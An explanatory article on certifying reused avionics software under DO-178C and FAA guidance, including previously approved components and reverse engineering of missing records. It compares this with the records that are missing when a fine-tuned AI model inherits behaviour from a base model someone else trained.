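# Certifying systems built on inherited components: reused avionics software and fine-tuned AI models

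## What certifiers ask of software, and what a fine-tuned model inherits

Certification is an authority's formal acceptance that a product meets the applicable safety rules. An airliner needs certification before it can carry passengers, and the authority examines its software as well as its wings and engines. The developer supplies assurance, meaning planned activities and evidence that justify confidence that a system meets its requirements. For software, much of that evidence consists of records people made while writing it.

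That causes trouble whenever a developer builds on an existing component. Another company may hold the records, have lost them, or never have kept any. Avionics firms have dealt with this problem for decades. Developers of AI products now face a similar one, since many of them fine-tune a model that another organisation trained.

### Why testing is not enough

Running the finished software to see how often it fails is not a workable alternative for the most critical functions, because the target failure rates are too low. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the usual figure from the requirement that all of an aircraft's systems together cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. It assumes that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and allows each a hundredth of that rate, or one occurrence in a billion hours.

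In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate a rate of that order by testing. They took a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the figure above, and assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant rate. Solving 1 − e^(−10/μ) = 10⁻⁹ gives an average time to failure, μ, of about 10¹⁰ hours. With n copies on test at once, the expected wait for the first failure is μ/n, which is about 1.14 million years for one copy and 114 years for 10,000. Relaxing the target to one failure in a billion hours only divides those times by ten. The testers would also have to wait for several failures to get a decent estimate, because one provides little evidence.

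Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could extrapolate from the rate at which a program improves as they remove bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. A flight control system that takes ten inputs a second would need that chance to be about 3 in 10¹⁵. If the trend held, the program would reach that level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The same arithmetic limits what testers can conclude from service history, the record of a component's past operation.

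Authorities therefore ask how the developers worked. For a warning that sounds when cabin pressure falls too low, a system requirement states that the aircraft must warn the crew. A high-level software requirement gives the pressure at which the warning must sound and how quickly. Low-level requirements spell out the logic in enough detail to program from, the source code implements it, and test cases check the result. For the most critical software, engineers keep links between all of these in both directions. A reviewer can follow the links forward to check that the code implements every requirement, and backward to check that every piece of code serves one. Code with no requirement behind it is a problem even if it works, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes it as a certification finding in its own right.

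Such records give reason to think that the developers knew what the software should do, and that somebody checked that it does this and nothing else. No accepted formula turns the records into a failure rate.

### DO-178C

In civil aviation, DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, sets out these expectations. RTCA, an American standards body, published it in December 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issues the same text as ED-12C.

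DO-178C is a voluntary standard, not a law. The binding US rule for large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1309, covers equipment and systems in general, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes ways of complying with it in a separate circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). For software, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one means of compliance among possible others. A company that chooses this route must follow DO-178C in all applicable respects, which means satisfying every objective for its software level and producing the records to prove it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a matching text, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), which allows a company to propose another route if it ensures an equivalent level of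 software safety and EASA approves it.

The software level is set by a safety assessment of the whole system, based on how bad the consequences would be if the software went wrong. The level determines how much evidence the developer must provide. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) gives the number of objectives for Levels A to D. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, a vendor's page, gives the same figures and also lists zero objectives for Level E.

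| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition within a decision, each shown to change the outcome on its own |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every decision, with each of its outcomes |
| C | Major: much heavier crew workload, physical distress | 62 | Every statement |
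| D | Minor: slight loss of capability or comfort | 26 | No set measure |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No set measure |

An objective is a result the developer must achieve, such as making the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements. DO-178C suggests activities for meeting objectives, and an applicant may substitute others if the authority agrees. The proof goes into the life cycle data, DO-178C's term for the records of development. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists 22 kinds. Five are plans, and three are standards for requirements, design and code. Most of the others are products of the work: requirements, design description, source code, test cases and results, problem reports, and the trace data linking them.

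It is hard to judge whether something else is equivalent to all this, because DO-178C seldom explains why its objectives are enough. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA report for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to write out the document's implied reasoning as an assurance case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. A safety case is an assurance case which argues that a system is safe enough for a stated use. At Level D, three objectives together have to establish that the high-level requirements satisfactorily refine the system requirements: compliance with them, accuracy and consistency, and traceability. Holloway and Graydon found no reason in DO-178C or its supporting document why those three should suffice, so their argument could only assert that they do. A company that lacks one of the records and wants to offer a substitute must therefore first work out what the record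 was for.

### How developers make one model from another

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on a very large set of numbers called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights automatically. It repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the wanted one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers then usually freeze the weights and ship them.

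Pretraining is the first round of training and usually by far the most expensive. A language model is pretrained on enormous quantities of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller body of data or tasks to change its behaviour. The existing model is called the base model, even if someone has already fine-tuned it, and the result is called a derivative model.

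Full fine-tuning may change every weight. Another method uses fewer computing resources by keeping all the inherited weights unchanged and training a small add-on called an adapter. If one layer of the network has a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix W, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. In a common design, the developer trains two thin matrices, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), and the network computes with W + BA in place of W. These matrices add 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the number in W.

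A model can also inherit behaviour through distillation. A developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, often larger model, the teacher. The student can pick up the teacher's behaviour without containing any of the teacher's weights, so tracing the origin of a model's weights does not always reveal the origin of its behaviour.

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 at 4 bits. But four bits can represent only 16 different values, so quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest one. Suppose the 16 values are evenly spaced from −1 to 1. If fine-tuning changed a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, both numbers round to 0.333, which erases the change. Practical schemes fit the values to small groups of weights at a time, but they still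 round the weights.

These steps are easy to chain together. Suppose a large laboratory pretrains a general model, and another company fine-tunes it for customer service and offers the result for download. A firm that sells a booking assistant to dental clinics then fine-tunes the customer-service model on 5,000 conversations about appointments and quantises it to run on the computer at the reception desk. The booking firm knows its own 5,000 conversations well, but it has seen none of the text used to pretrain the laboratory's model, and the customer-service company may have published a page or two about its own training.

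How much a fine-tuned model inherits is disputed. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, argues that most language models in use outside the United States and China are fine-tuned descendants of a few pretrained families, and that fine-tuning leaves five decisive properties in place: what the model knows, how it splits text into tokens, its associations and cultural defaults, hidden contents such as memorised data and backdoors, and the licence. Câmara, who founded a company that develops language models, measures only the tokenisation, which is easy to check, and relies on earlier studies for the rest. With a commercial tokeniser from 2024, the same text takes 6.8 times as many tokens in Amharic as in English, and extra training on Amharic doesn't change this unless the developer also replaces the tokeniser. "Decisive" seems too strong as a general claim, because fine-tuning can change much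 of a model's everyday manner.

### Where an unwanted behaviour comes from

A fault in the booking assistant can come from any stage of its training. If most of the pretraining text came from American websites, the assistant may book 4/5 as the fifth of April when the patient meant the fourth of May. If the customer-service company, an earlier developer, fine-tuned its model never to quote prices, the assistant may refuse to tell a patient what a filling costs. And if nearly all the sample conversations in the booking firm's own fine-tuning ended in a morning appointment, the assistant may push mornings on everyone.

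The muddled dates and the refusal to quote prices are inherited dispositions, which are tendencies that a derivative model gets from its base model and not from its own fine-tuning. The booking firm can look for one by testing the customer-service model it started from with the same questions. If that model also refuses to quote prices, the refusal predates the firm's fine-tuning. To tell whether it came from the customer-service company's work or the laboratory's pretraining, the firm would also need the laboratory's original model, which it may not be able to get. Failing to find a behaviour in the customer-service model is weaker evidence, since the behaviour may appear only with wording that nobody tried.

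The firm can correct its own conversations and train again, but it cannot correct the data used in the earlier stages. It will probably try to counter the inherited disposition to refuse by training on a few hundred examples in which the assistant quotes prices. The refusals stop in the firm's tests, but they return after the firm quantises the model, or when a patient writes in Portuguese. Resurfacing is the return of an inherited disposition that fine-tuning had appeared to remove.

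An avionics engineer would use trace data to follow unexplained behaviour from the code back to a requirement. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) explain that this fails for a neural network because a training algorithm set the weights, and people cannot in practice match their values to particular functions. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise also helps little, because the code is a short run of arithmetic. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which one randomly chosen input exercised all of it. They do find a solution at Level D, where DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements and the trained network can take the place of those requirements. This solution works only for networks whose weights stay frozen in operation, and it leaves the traceability problem unsolved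 at Levels A to C.

A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model therefore lacks two kinds of records. Some, such as the training data and the earlier developers' aims and test results, exist but belong to other people. No one has a trace from the weights to requirements, and even the laboratory that pretrained the model could not produce one. Aviation has a similar problem with software of unknown provenance, meaning existing software whose development records are missing or inadequate, although an engineer who has the source code can at least read it. In both fields, anyone who wants to build on such a component has to work out what can substitute for the missing records.

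## Reusing avionics software that was approved before

Entirely new avionics, airframes and engines are rare. Most aviation software projects derive from existing systems, according to O'Reilly's *Software Reuse*, so developers often need to know how much of their earlier certification evidence still counts.

The simplest case is software that an authority has already approved, because someone has already produced the records and the authority has had a chance to examine them. The developer still has to show that the old approval covers the new use and supply new evidence wherever it doesn't.

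### Section 12.1 of DO-178C

Previously developed software is existing software that a developer wants to reuse, with or without changes. DO-178C covers it in section 12.1. The FAA's comparison of DO-178C with DO-178B, the 1992 edition, lists five of that section's six subsections as unchanged.

Subsection 12.1.1 covers modifications. The developer must analyse each proposed change, then reverify the changed code and everything the change affects. Subsection 12.1.2 covers a move to a different aircraft, where the safety assessment may require a higher software level. Subsection 12.1.4 covers software whose existing records don't meet the requirements of the new use. The developer must upgrade the development baseline, which consists of the approved software, its records and the processes that produced them.

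Subsection 12.1.3, which the 2011 revision expanded, covers a new application or development environment. If a company uses a tool to generate source code from a design, switching tools or changing the tool's settings may change the code, so the company must analyse the effect. With a new processor, the developer has to work out which components need changing, which of the old tests of software and hardware together to run again, and how much else to verify. The FAA notes that the developer will always have to run a minimum set of tests, however similar the two processors are.

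The last two subsections cover configuration management and quality assurance. Under configuration management, which keeps track of versions, the developer must be able to trace the old product and its records to the new application, and must track problems and fixes across all the applications that share a component. Quality assurance staff must check that the component meets the criteria for its new level and that the plans record any change of process. Elsewhere, DO-178C, the 2011 revision, extended both duties to suppliers.

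The revision also added an instruction at the start of section 12.1 for developers to evaluate any unresolved problem reports for their effect on the new use. For example, a display might freeze for two seconds when the crew changes units from pounds to kilograms. An airline that always uses kilograms can accept that bug, but the next customer may not be able to.

### A component in the FAA's flow chart

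Section 12.1 of DO-178C sorts reuse by type. The FAA accepts DO-178C as a means of compliance in its circular AC 20-115D, which includes a flow chart showing the order of the decisions. The flow chart covers "legacy software", meaning software the FAA approved under DO-178B or either of the two editions before it. EASA's corresponding text follows the same steps.

Suppose a company wrote the software for a fuel computer in the late 1980s, and the FAA approved it under DO-178A at Level 2. Three customers now want to use it. One wants it unchanged for a function that needs Level B, another wants it for a function that needs Level A, and the third wants it at Level B with some modifications.

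For all three, the company first checks the software's record in the aircraft that already carry it. It looks for safety-related difficulties in service, airworthiness directives (an authority's binding orders to correct an unsafe condition), and open problem reports that could affect safety in the new installation. If it finds any, it must plan how to resolve them. It must also correct known faults in its development process before it reuses or modifies anything. For example, if an audit found that reviewers had signed off test results without reading them, the company would have to correct the review process as well as fix the bug that slipped through. The FAA may ask for proof that the company has closed such findings. The circular sets no minimum number of flying hours at this step, so software that has hardly flown can pass it.

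Next, the company checks whether the old software level is high enough. The levels A to E date from 1992. The original DO-178 of 1982 had three categories called Critical, Essential and Non-essential, and DO-178A of 1985 had Levels 1 to 3. AC 20-115D and its European counterpart accept these combinations:

| Level the new function needs | Accepted from DO-178B | Accepted from DO-178A | Accepted from DO-178 |
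|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | Critical |
| B | A, B | 1, 2 | Critical; Essential only if an authority has already accepted the software for Level B |
| C | A, B, C | 1, 2 | Critical, Essential |
| D | A, B, C, D | 1, 2 | Critical, Essential |

The fuel software is therefore good enough for both Level B customers but not for the Level A customer. The FAA used to be more cautious about Level B. Its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017), an order to its own staff, contained a table from 2003 that marked Level 2 software in a Level B function "NO/Analyze", meaning that the company and the authority had to agree on extra analysis before the software could qualify. AC 20-115D accepts the software without that analysis and gives no reason for the change.

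The company now has little left to do for the customer who wants the software unchanged at Level B. The original approval may serve as the basis for the software in the new system, so the company doesn't have to rerun its tests to DO-178C's standard or write trace data that DO-178A never required. The new system still needs its own installation approval. The company cannot declare the software equivalent to DO-178C, because the FAA allows that for unmodified software only after a baseline upgrade.

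### Upgrading for Level A

The Level A customer's project needs that upgrade even if the code doesn't change. For software approved under DO-178 or DO-178A, the company must follow section 12.1.4 of DO-178C and bring all its processes up to date. If the FAA had approved the software under DO-178B, the company could have chosen the DO-178B version of the section instead. It can keep the sound parts of the old records but has to fill the gaps, perhaps by reverse engineering the missing documents.

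Testing is likely to be one of the biggest gaps. The FAA's order explains that DO-178A indicated that tests should exercise the software's logic and computations, but didn't specify how thoroughly. Suppose the fuel computer sounds a warning if the tank is low, the aircraft is in flight and the crew has not silenced the alarm. An old test suite might contain just two tests of this decision, one in which the warning sounds and one in which it doesn't. Level A requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome on its own. That takes at least four tests here, one with all three conditions true and three with a different condition false each time.

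Once the company has upgraded its software baseline and all its processes, it may declare the software equivalent to software that satisfies DO-178C. After that, it must use processes that satisfy DO-178C for every modification.

Redesigning the surrounding system can sometimes lower the level that an old component needs to meet, which avoids an upgrade. The FAA's order gave the example of a navigation system running on a previously developed operating system, where losing the navigation display is a minor failure but a misleading display is a major one. If the designers isolate the navigation function so that a fault in the operating system can only cause a loss of navigation, the operating system needs to meet only the Level D objectives. The applicant has to prove the isolation and show that a shared fault could not disable several identical functions at once and cause something worse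 than a minor failure.

### What a modification affects

The company must carry out a change impact analysis for the customer who wants modifications. This study identifies what a modification affects and what must therefore be verified again. The FAA's order listed ten kinds of analysis that the study may need.

Suppose the company changes the filter that smooths the fuel reading when fuel sloshes in the tank. It traces the change to the requirements, code and test cases that involve the filter. It follows the smoothed reading to every component that uses it, including the low-fuel warning, which might now sound later. It looks for changes in the order components run, in inputs and outputs, and in the compiler and other tools. It also checks that the new filter hasn't weakened any barrier between components or made new maintenance mandatory.

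Memory and timing need checking too. Software that must finish its work every 20 milliseconds and takes 17 has a 15% timing margin. Adding a filter that takes 1.2 milliseconds reduces the margin to 9%. The order gave a timing margin below 10% and a memory margin below 5% as examples of changes that could harm safety.

The number of changed lines is a poor guide to how much a change matters, since a one-line change to a safety monitor could be major. The order ruled out using the line count to classify a change as minor. Its examples of changes that might be minor included giving a gain (a multiplier in a control calculation) a new value within a range the developer had already tested.

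The analysis divides the software into changed parts, unchanged parts that the change affects, and unaffected parts. Under the order, affected but unchanged parts needed tests of their connections to other components and of the affected functions, but not a new measurement of how much of their internal code the tests exercised. Unaffected parts kept their old approval. This makes modification much cheaper than starting again, but the company must be able to trace the effects of a change through the software. If it misses a connection, the components affected through that connection keep an approval that may no longer be justified.

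### Which edition the changes must follow

The company can make its modifications under DO-178A, the edition the software was originally approved under, if it has maintained its old plans, processes and development environment and can still use them. In practice, it needs a working copy of the 1980s compiler and of whatever the old tests ran on. It also cannot claim to have satisfied DO-178C. If it uses model-based development, object-oriented technology or formal methods (mathematical proofs about software), the FAA must have accepted its processes for these techniques on an earlier certified project.

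If the company fails any of these conditions, it must update all its processes to DO-178C and make the modifications under section 12.1. It may then declare the software equivalent to satisfying DO-178C, and the FAA says this declaration covers both the modified and unmodified code. The circular doesn't require the company to retest the unmodified code to DO-178C's standard, so the declaration doesn't prove that every line went through the tests DO-178C requires of new software. The FAA's older order was similarly lenient about labels, allowing some equipment to carry a DO-178B nameplate after a major change if a majority of the software complied.

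The circular is stricter about tools. Tool qualification means showing that a company can rely on a tool when nobody checks its output by other means. A company may declare its software equivalent to DO-178C even if it used old, unmodified tools that were never qualified under DO-178C, but it may not declare the tools themselves equivalent. If it uses a new tool to modify its DO-178A software, it must use DO-178C's criteria to decide whether the tool needs qualification.

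### Code that the new aircraft does not need

Reused software often contains functions that its new owner doesn't need. The fuel computer may include code for pumping fuel between four tanks, while the new aircraft has only two. That code implements a requirement from the old project, and the developers have deliberately switched it off. DO-178C calls this deactivated code. The term also covers code that runs only in certain configurations, such as an option that only some airlines buy.

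Dead code, unlike deactivated code, is in the program because of a design error. DO-178C treats it as one kind of extraneous code, a term introduced in 2011 for any code that engineers cannot trace to a system or software requirement. The developer normally has to remove dead code and check whether the removal affects anything else. Deactivated code may stay if the developer shows that it cannot run by accident or interfere with the rest of the software.

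Some developers working under DO-178B focused only on the mechanism that deactivated the code. According to the FAA, DO-178C makes clear that the deactivated code must also meet the standard. So the company must examine the four-tank code even though a setting disables it.

Dead code is harder to distinguish from deactivated code after software moves to new hardware or a new application, because the tests may no longer reach the same parts of the program. Engineers then have to explain each stretch of code that the tests miss. It may be deactivated, dead, or necessary but without a test.

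### Components approved for reuse

A company that buys a component usually doesn't own the component's old records, as the fuel computer's maker does. Before 2004, a supplier of an avionics operating system had to either submit its records again and repeat the work for each customer's system, or trace the records back through an earlier approval and argue that they were still valid. There was no procedure for passing accepted data directly from one company's project to another's.

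The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (AC 20-148, 2004) created a process for accepting software components for reuse. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) reported that an FAA engineer called it "a first in avionics", but that companies were still weighing the cost of adopting it against uncertain benefits. The FAA wrote the circular for DO-178B and still lists it as guidance on its *Software & Airborne Electronic Hardware* page.

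For each DO-178B objective that applies at the component's software level, the supplier states whether it wants full, partial or no credit. It also gives its evidence and assumptions and lists the work that remains for the integrator, the company that builds the component into a system. If any work remains for an objective, the supplier can get at most partial credit for it, however clearly it has described that work.

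The FAA writes an acceptance letter after it certifies the first product containing the component. Later projects can use the component without another FAA review of its data if the component is unchanged, the projects stay within the limits in the letter, and no new safety or performance concerns come up. The supplier may keep its source code and some other records in escrow to protect trade secrets, but the authority must be able to inspect them.

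The letter does not approve the component for any other aircraft. The integrator must still:

- confirm the supplier's assumptions, for example that the compiler and its settings are the same;
- complete every objective for which the supplier received partial or no credit;
- measure timing and memory use on the actual computer, and test the component together with the rest of the software and hardware;
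- check how data and control pass between the component and everything connected to it;
- review the open problem reports, and on later projects the component's record in service, for anything that matters in this system;
- trace the aircraft's own requirements to the component.

The supplier generally cannot do that last job, because it wrote an operating system for many possible customers and probably knew little about any particular aircraft's requirements. The FAA also expects that suppliers will mostly be unable to confirm that their design decisions are safe for the whole system.

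The supplier must keep a list of the component's users and agree with them on a process for sharing reports of problems in service. The component may lose its reusable status if an airworthiness directive is issued against one system that contains it, and it loses that status automatically if it is modified. After a modification, the parties must carry out a change impact analysis and get the component accepted again as part of a project. An integrator that modifies the component without the supplier's help becomes responsible for meeting all the objectives that apply to the component. Under an equivalent rule for AI, fine-tuning the customer-service model would make the booking firm responsible for the whole model.

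### Whether old approvals deserve this much trust

One objection is that these arrangements let outdated practice persist. The fuel software can go into a new aircraft at Level B, where a failure could kill a few people, even if nobody measured how many of its decisions the tests exercised. The company can keep modifying it under a 1985 standard for as long as it keeps the old environment running. The FAA acknowledged in its order that legacy software may not have had the level of testing assurance that DO-178B calls for, and that the earlier editions lacked well-defined acceptance criteria for several objectives.

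The FAA's AC 20-115D even lets companies write new software using their established DO-178B processes. The processes must have no known deficiencies and no significant changes, and they must already have produced software at the same level or higher for a certified product. The company also can't claim to have satisfied DO-178C.

The FAA has become more lenient about modifications. The older order covered companies that modified legacy software and moved it to an aircraft whose agreed standard was DO-178B. Unless the change was minor, it required them to apply DO-178B to all the changes and every component they affected. AC 20-115D lets a company use the edition of DO-178 from the original approval if the company meets the conditions on plans and environment.

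The reply to the objection is that an authority has already approved the software, it has no unresolved safety problems in service, and the conditions of its use have not changed. In its order, the FAA used the first two points to justify leaving the unaffected parts of modified software alone, and added that service experience further reduces the risk of hidden errors. Compulsory upgrades would also carry some risk, since engineers can break working code when they change it.

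This is a reasonable defence of unchanged software in an unchanged role. A clean history adds only limited support, given Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, so the defence depends heavily on conditions staying the same. AC 20-115D is less explicit about that than the order it replaced. Under the order, the original approval carried over to the same aircraft, or to one where DO-178B did not apply, only if the system was "being used in exactly the same way as originally certified". Where DO-178B did apply, the company needed a new assessment if the operational use was significantly different. The order gave the example of an air data computer, which calculates altitude and airspeed, moving from piston aircraft that flew below 14,500 feet to a corporate jet at 50,000 feet.

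The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) replaced the order and deleted that chapter along with eleven others, on the grounds that newer circulars covered their topics or that the FAA had removed them. The flow chart in AC 20-115D has no step for comparing the old use with the new one, so that comparison now depends on section 12.1 of DO-178C and on the safety assessment for the new aircraft. An engineer who followed only the flow chart could reuse the piston aircraft's software at up to 50,000 feet if its software level was high enough and its record was clean.

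## Rebuilding missing records: an FAA study of reverse engineering

A company that reuses approved software usually has some records, even if they are sparse by modern standards. Other companies have working code but almost no records. Their programmers may have built a prototype to find out what a system needed to do, then kept it because it worked. Or the code may come from an open-source project that never had written requirements.

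These companies can try reverse engineering. DO-178C defines it as "the process of developing higher level software data from existing ..." (quoted in Rierson, *Reverse Engineering*). DO-178B defined it more narrowly, as "the method of extracting software design information from the source code" (quoted in Rierson and Lingberg, 2003, *Reverse engineering of software life cycle data in certification projects*). Engineers usually start with the source code, write low-level requirements that describe it, and then write high-level requirements that describe those.

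Section 12.1.4 of DO-178B allows reverse engineering in a baseline upgrade. But another passage describes low-level requirements as developed from the high-level ones. Read literally, that rules out writing low-level requirements from the code.

### What CAST-18 warned about

Companies that proposed reverse engineering went about it in different ways, and authorities had to judge each proposal separately. In 2003 the Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), an international group of regulators, set out its concerns in a position paper known as CAST-18. They included:

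- recovered requirements that are barely more abstract than the code;
- a lack of people who know what the code was meant to do;
- requirements that do not connect to the aircraft's system requirements, so that nobody notices a missing safety function;
- code that is still changing and has no documented service history;
- plans that describe a conventional process, so that the authority learns about the reverse engineering late.

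Rierson and Lingberg similarly complained that year that some developers treated reverse engineering as a way to generate documents, when its purpose should be to establish that the software does what the system requires.

CAST-18 was never binding. The FAA's *Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST)* page describes the team's papers as neither policy nor guidance, and the team has been inactive since 2016. In 2009 the FAA commissioned two companies, Certification Services and Verocel, to study reverse engineering. The aim was to develop a framework to help the FAA write future policy (Verocel, 2009). The resulting report was *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems* (Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels, 2016). Romanski was Verocel's president, and Verocel sells reverse engineering to avionics firms, so the three knew the work well but also had a commercial interest in its acceptance.

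### How a wrong requirement passes its own test

Suppose the system requirements state that the fuel computer must warn the crew when 500 kg of fuel or less remains, but the programmer wrote `fuel < 500` instead of `fuel <= 500`. The gauge reports fuel in steps of 100 kg, so the warning sounds at 400 kg instead of 500. If the engines burn 40 kg a minute, the crew hears it two and a half minutes late.

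Years later, an engineer who has only the code writes a low-level requirement for this function: "The software shall sound the low-fuel warning when the fuel quantity is below 500 kg." That describes the code accurately. A tester writes two tests from the requirement, one at each reading, and the software passes both.

| | Reading of 400 kg | Reading of 500 kg |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement | Warning | Warning |
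| Code | Warning | No warning |
| Recovered requirement | Warning | No warning |
| Result the test expects | Warning | No warning |

The tests exercise both outcomes of the decision, and the trace data link the code, the requirement and the tests. A reviewer who compares the requirement with the code finds that they match exactly, so the records look complete even though the warning still comes late.

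Test generators that work from the code's structure have the same flaw. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* (2014), Romanski warned that they risk "testing what the code does rather than checking what it's supposed to do".

Some mistakes are easier to catch because the code contradicts itself. Romanski and colleagues give the example of a buffer with positions numbered 0 to 9 and a loop that runs from 1 to 10. A careful reader can see that either the buffer or the loop is wrong without knowing what the program is for. A mistake in `fuel < 500` is harder to catch because that line contradicts nothing else in the program.

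Reverse engineering can also hide code that should not be there. Suppose a programmer left in a few lines that collect data for debugging. With conventionally written requirements, none would cover those lines, and the coverage measurement would probably show that no test reached them. But an engineer who writes requirements for everything in the code will write one for the debugging lines too. A tester then writes a test for that requirement, and the dead code no longer shows up as untested.

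Missing functions are even harder to find from the code alone. In another of the study's examples, programmers wrote code for a signal that could be red or green. Somebody later added amber to the list of possible values, but nobody changed the code that responds to the signal. Requirements recovered from that code would cover only red and green. An engineer would have to check the interface specification, or know that the system needs a caution signal, to notice the gap.

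### The proposed framework

Romanski and colleagues' framework applies the same steps at each level of description. For low-level requirements, the engineers:

1. put the source code under version control, so that everyone works from the same copy, and check it against a coding standard;
2. write requirements from the code and any other documents they have, recording trace data and reporting faults as they go;
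3. review the new requirements for consistency and compliance with the project's standards;
4. review the code and the requirements against each other, and correct whichever is wrong.

They then write high-level requirements from the low-level ones in the same way. Finally, people who know how the finished system should behave compare the high-level requirements with the system requirements.

In conventional development, engineers start each step from a document they have reason to think is correct, but in reverse engineering they may know little or nothing about whether the code is correct. Romanski and colleagues accept that working upward from the code can show only that the recovered text is "a faithful representation" of it. To establish that the software is right, engineers have to compare the recovered text with the system requirements. In the fuel example, this is the first time anyone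 compares "500 kg or less" with "below 500 kg".

This comparison takes some care. In one of the study's examples, the system requirement is to inhibit reverse thrust if there is no weight on the wheels. The recovered requirement is that the signal REVERSE THRUST becomes true when a particular memory bit is zero. The two may agree, but the reviewer has to find out whether "true" means that reverse thrust is inhibited, whether zero means that there is no weight on the wheels, and how quickly the bit follows the real state of the wheels. A reviewer who assumes that the code must be right because the system works will link the two requirements without checking these points.

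Subject matter experts supply knowledge missing from the files. For the fuel computer, they might be a fuel system engineer and the original programmer, since one person is unlikely to know both the aircraft and the code well. Where the system requirements are vague, the fuel system engineer may be the only person who knows that the warning should sound at exactly 500 kg.

The framework also requires verification independent of the person who wrote the recovered text. Someone who has spent weeks describing working code may stop questioning it, and a fresh reader is more likely to notice an unjustified assumption. But a fresh reader who had only the code and the recovered requirement would still have approved the late fuel warning, because the two match. The reviewer also needs information that did not come from the code.

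Romanski and colleagues would also reject a low-level requirement that only restates the code, because an engineer can write one without understanding what the code is for, and tests based on it check only the implementation. A requirement too far from the code is also a problem, because reviewers can't follow the design decisions in between. Romanski and colleagues also want a separate requirement for every robustness check, such as a line that rejects a negative fuel reading, so that testers and safety engineers know about it.

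### The Ada runtime library

To validate the framework, Romanski and colleagues compared it with two projects Verocel had already completed. The software project involved a runtime library for Ada, a programming language common in avionics. A runtime library supports features of the language while a program runs, and its faults can affect any program that relies on it. Verocel had worked on a reduced version of the library from GNAT, an open-source Ada compiler. The researchers chose it because its licence lets anyone distribute the code and because the FAA had already accepted the library for software up to Level A on the Boeing 787.

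The library serves many kinds of program, so it had no aircraft system requirements. Verocel based the high-level requirements on the Ada 95 reference manual and on a document defining which parts of the language certified programs could use. It recovered the architecture and the low-level requirements from the source code, also using the manuals as a guide. Reviewers then checked the low-level requirements against the code and the high-level requirements.

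Staff at AdaCore, the company that develops GNAT, also reviewed the recovered material to confirm that it matched their intent. Verocel wrote tests from the finished requirements, not from the code, and measured how much of the code the tests exercised. The package went through four audits before the FAA's representatives approved it.

This was a favourable case for reverse engineering, because a public manual describes what each feature of Ada should do and Verocel could ask the library's developers questions. A company with a ten-year-old prototype whose programmer can't be found has neither advantage.

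Even so, Verocel could not recover everything. An engineer can work out from the code how accurate each of the library's mathematical functions is, but Verocel acknowledged that it could not deduce how accurate they were required to be.

Romanski and colleagues judged the project consistent with their framework but found two gaps. Verocel's company-wide plans did not formally provide for subject matter experts, and its review checklist had no item on whether the requirements were too close to the code. The comparison therefore shows that the FAA had accepted work much like what the framework describes, but not how reliably the method recovers the right requirements. To measure that, someone could give the same code to two separate teams and compare their results, or plant errors like `fuel < 500` and count how many go undetected.

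### The programmable logic project

The hardware project involved two programmable logic devices, chips that engineers configure to perform a particular function. The devices managed communication on circuit boards for a military aircraft and had to meet Level B of DO-254, the hardware counterpart of DO-178B.

The original plan did not include reverse engineering. The customer would write the requirements and design, and Verocel would verify them. But other teams needed a working platform, so the customer built one first, and the requirements it delivered were inadequate. Verocel then wrote low-level requirements from the chips' design code, the customer's documents and the specifications of the connected devices.

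In the process, Verocel's engineers found a timing weakness. Some signals were supposed to reach the chips in sequence, such as data followed by a signal that the data were ready. If both arrived together, the design treated them as if they had come in the right order. The engineers wanted a fixed margin between the signals, because temperature and small differences between components could shift the timing. The customer was reluctant to change a system that worked well in the laboratory. Verocel refused to support the certification audits until the customer dealt with the problem.

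The project also showed how easily expertise can be lost. The customer's expert on the platform left partway through, and the replacement knew it less well. By then, Verocel's engineers had learned enough to fill most of the gap, which a team at an earlier stage could not have done.

### Evidence from other projects

Verocel also analysed 13 of its reverse engineering projects, which covered about 250,000 lines of code, mostly Level A. Its engineers had recorded 2,064 serious problems, meaning ones the developer had to fix or justify leaving alone. They found 54% of these problems through analysis, mainly while writing requirements from the code, and 23% through reviews and other reading. They found the rest through tests and coverage analysis.

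This is good evidence that writing requirements from code exposes faults, because the code was already running and its developers had debugged it before Verocel received it. It is weaker evidence that reading works better than testing, because the engineers wrote the full test suite after the requirements, so the tests could find only the faults they had missed while reading the code.

### Acceptance and cost

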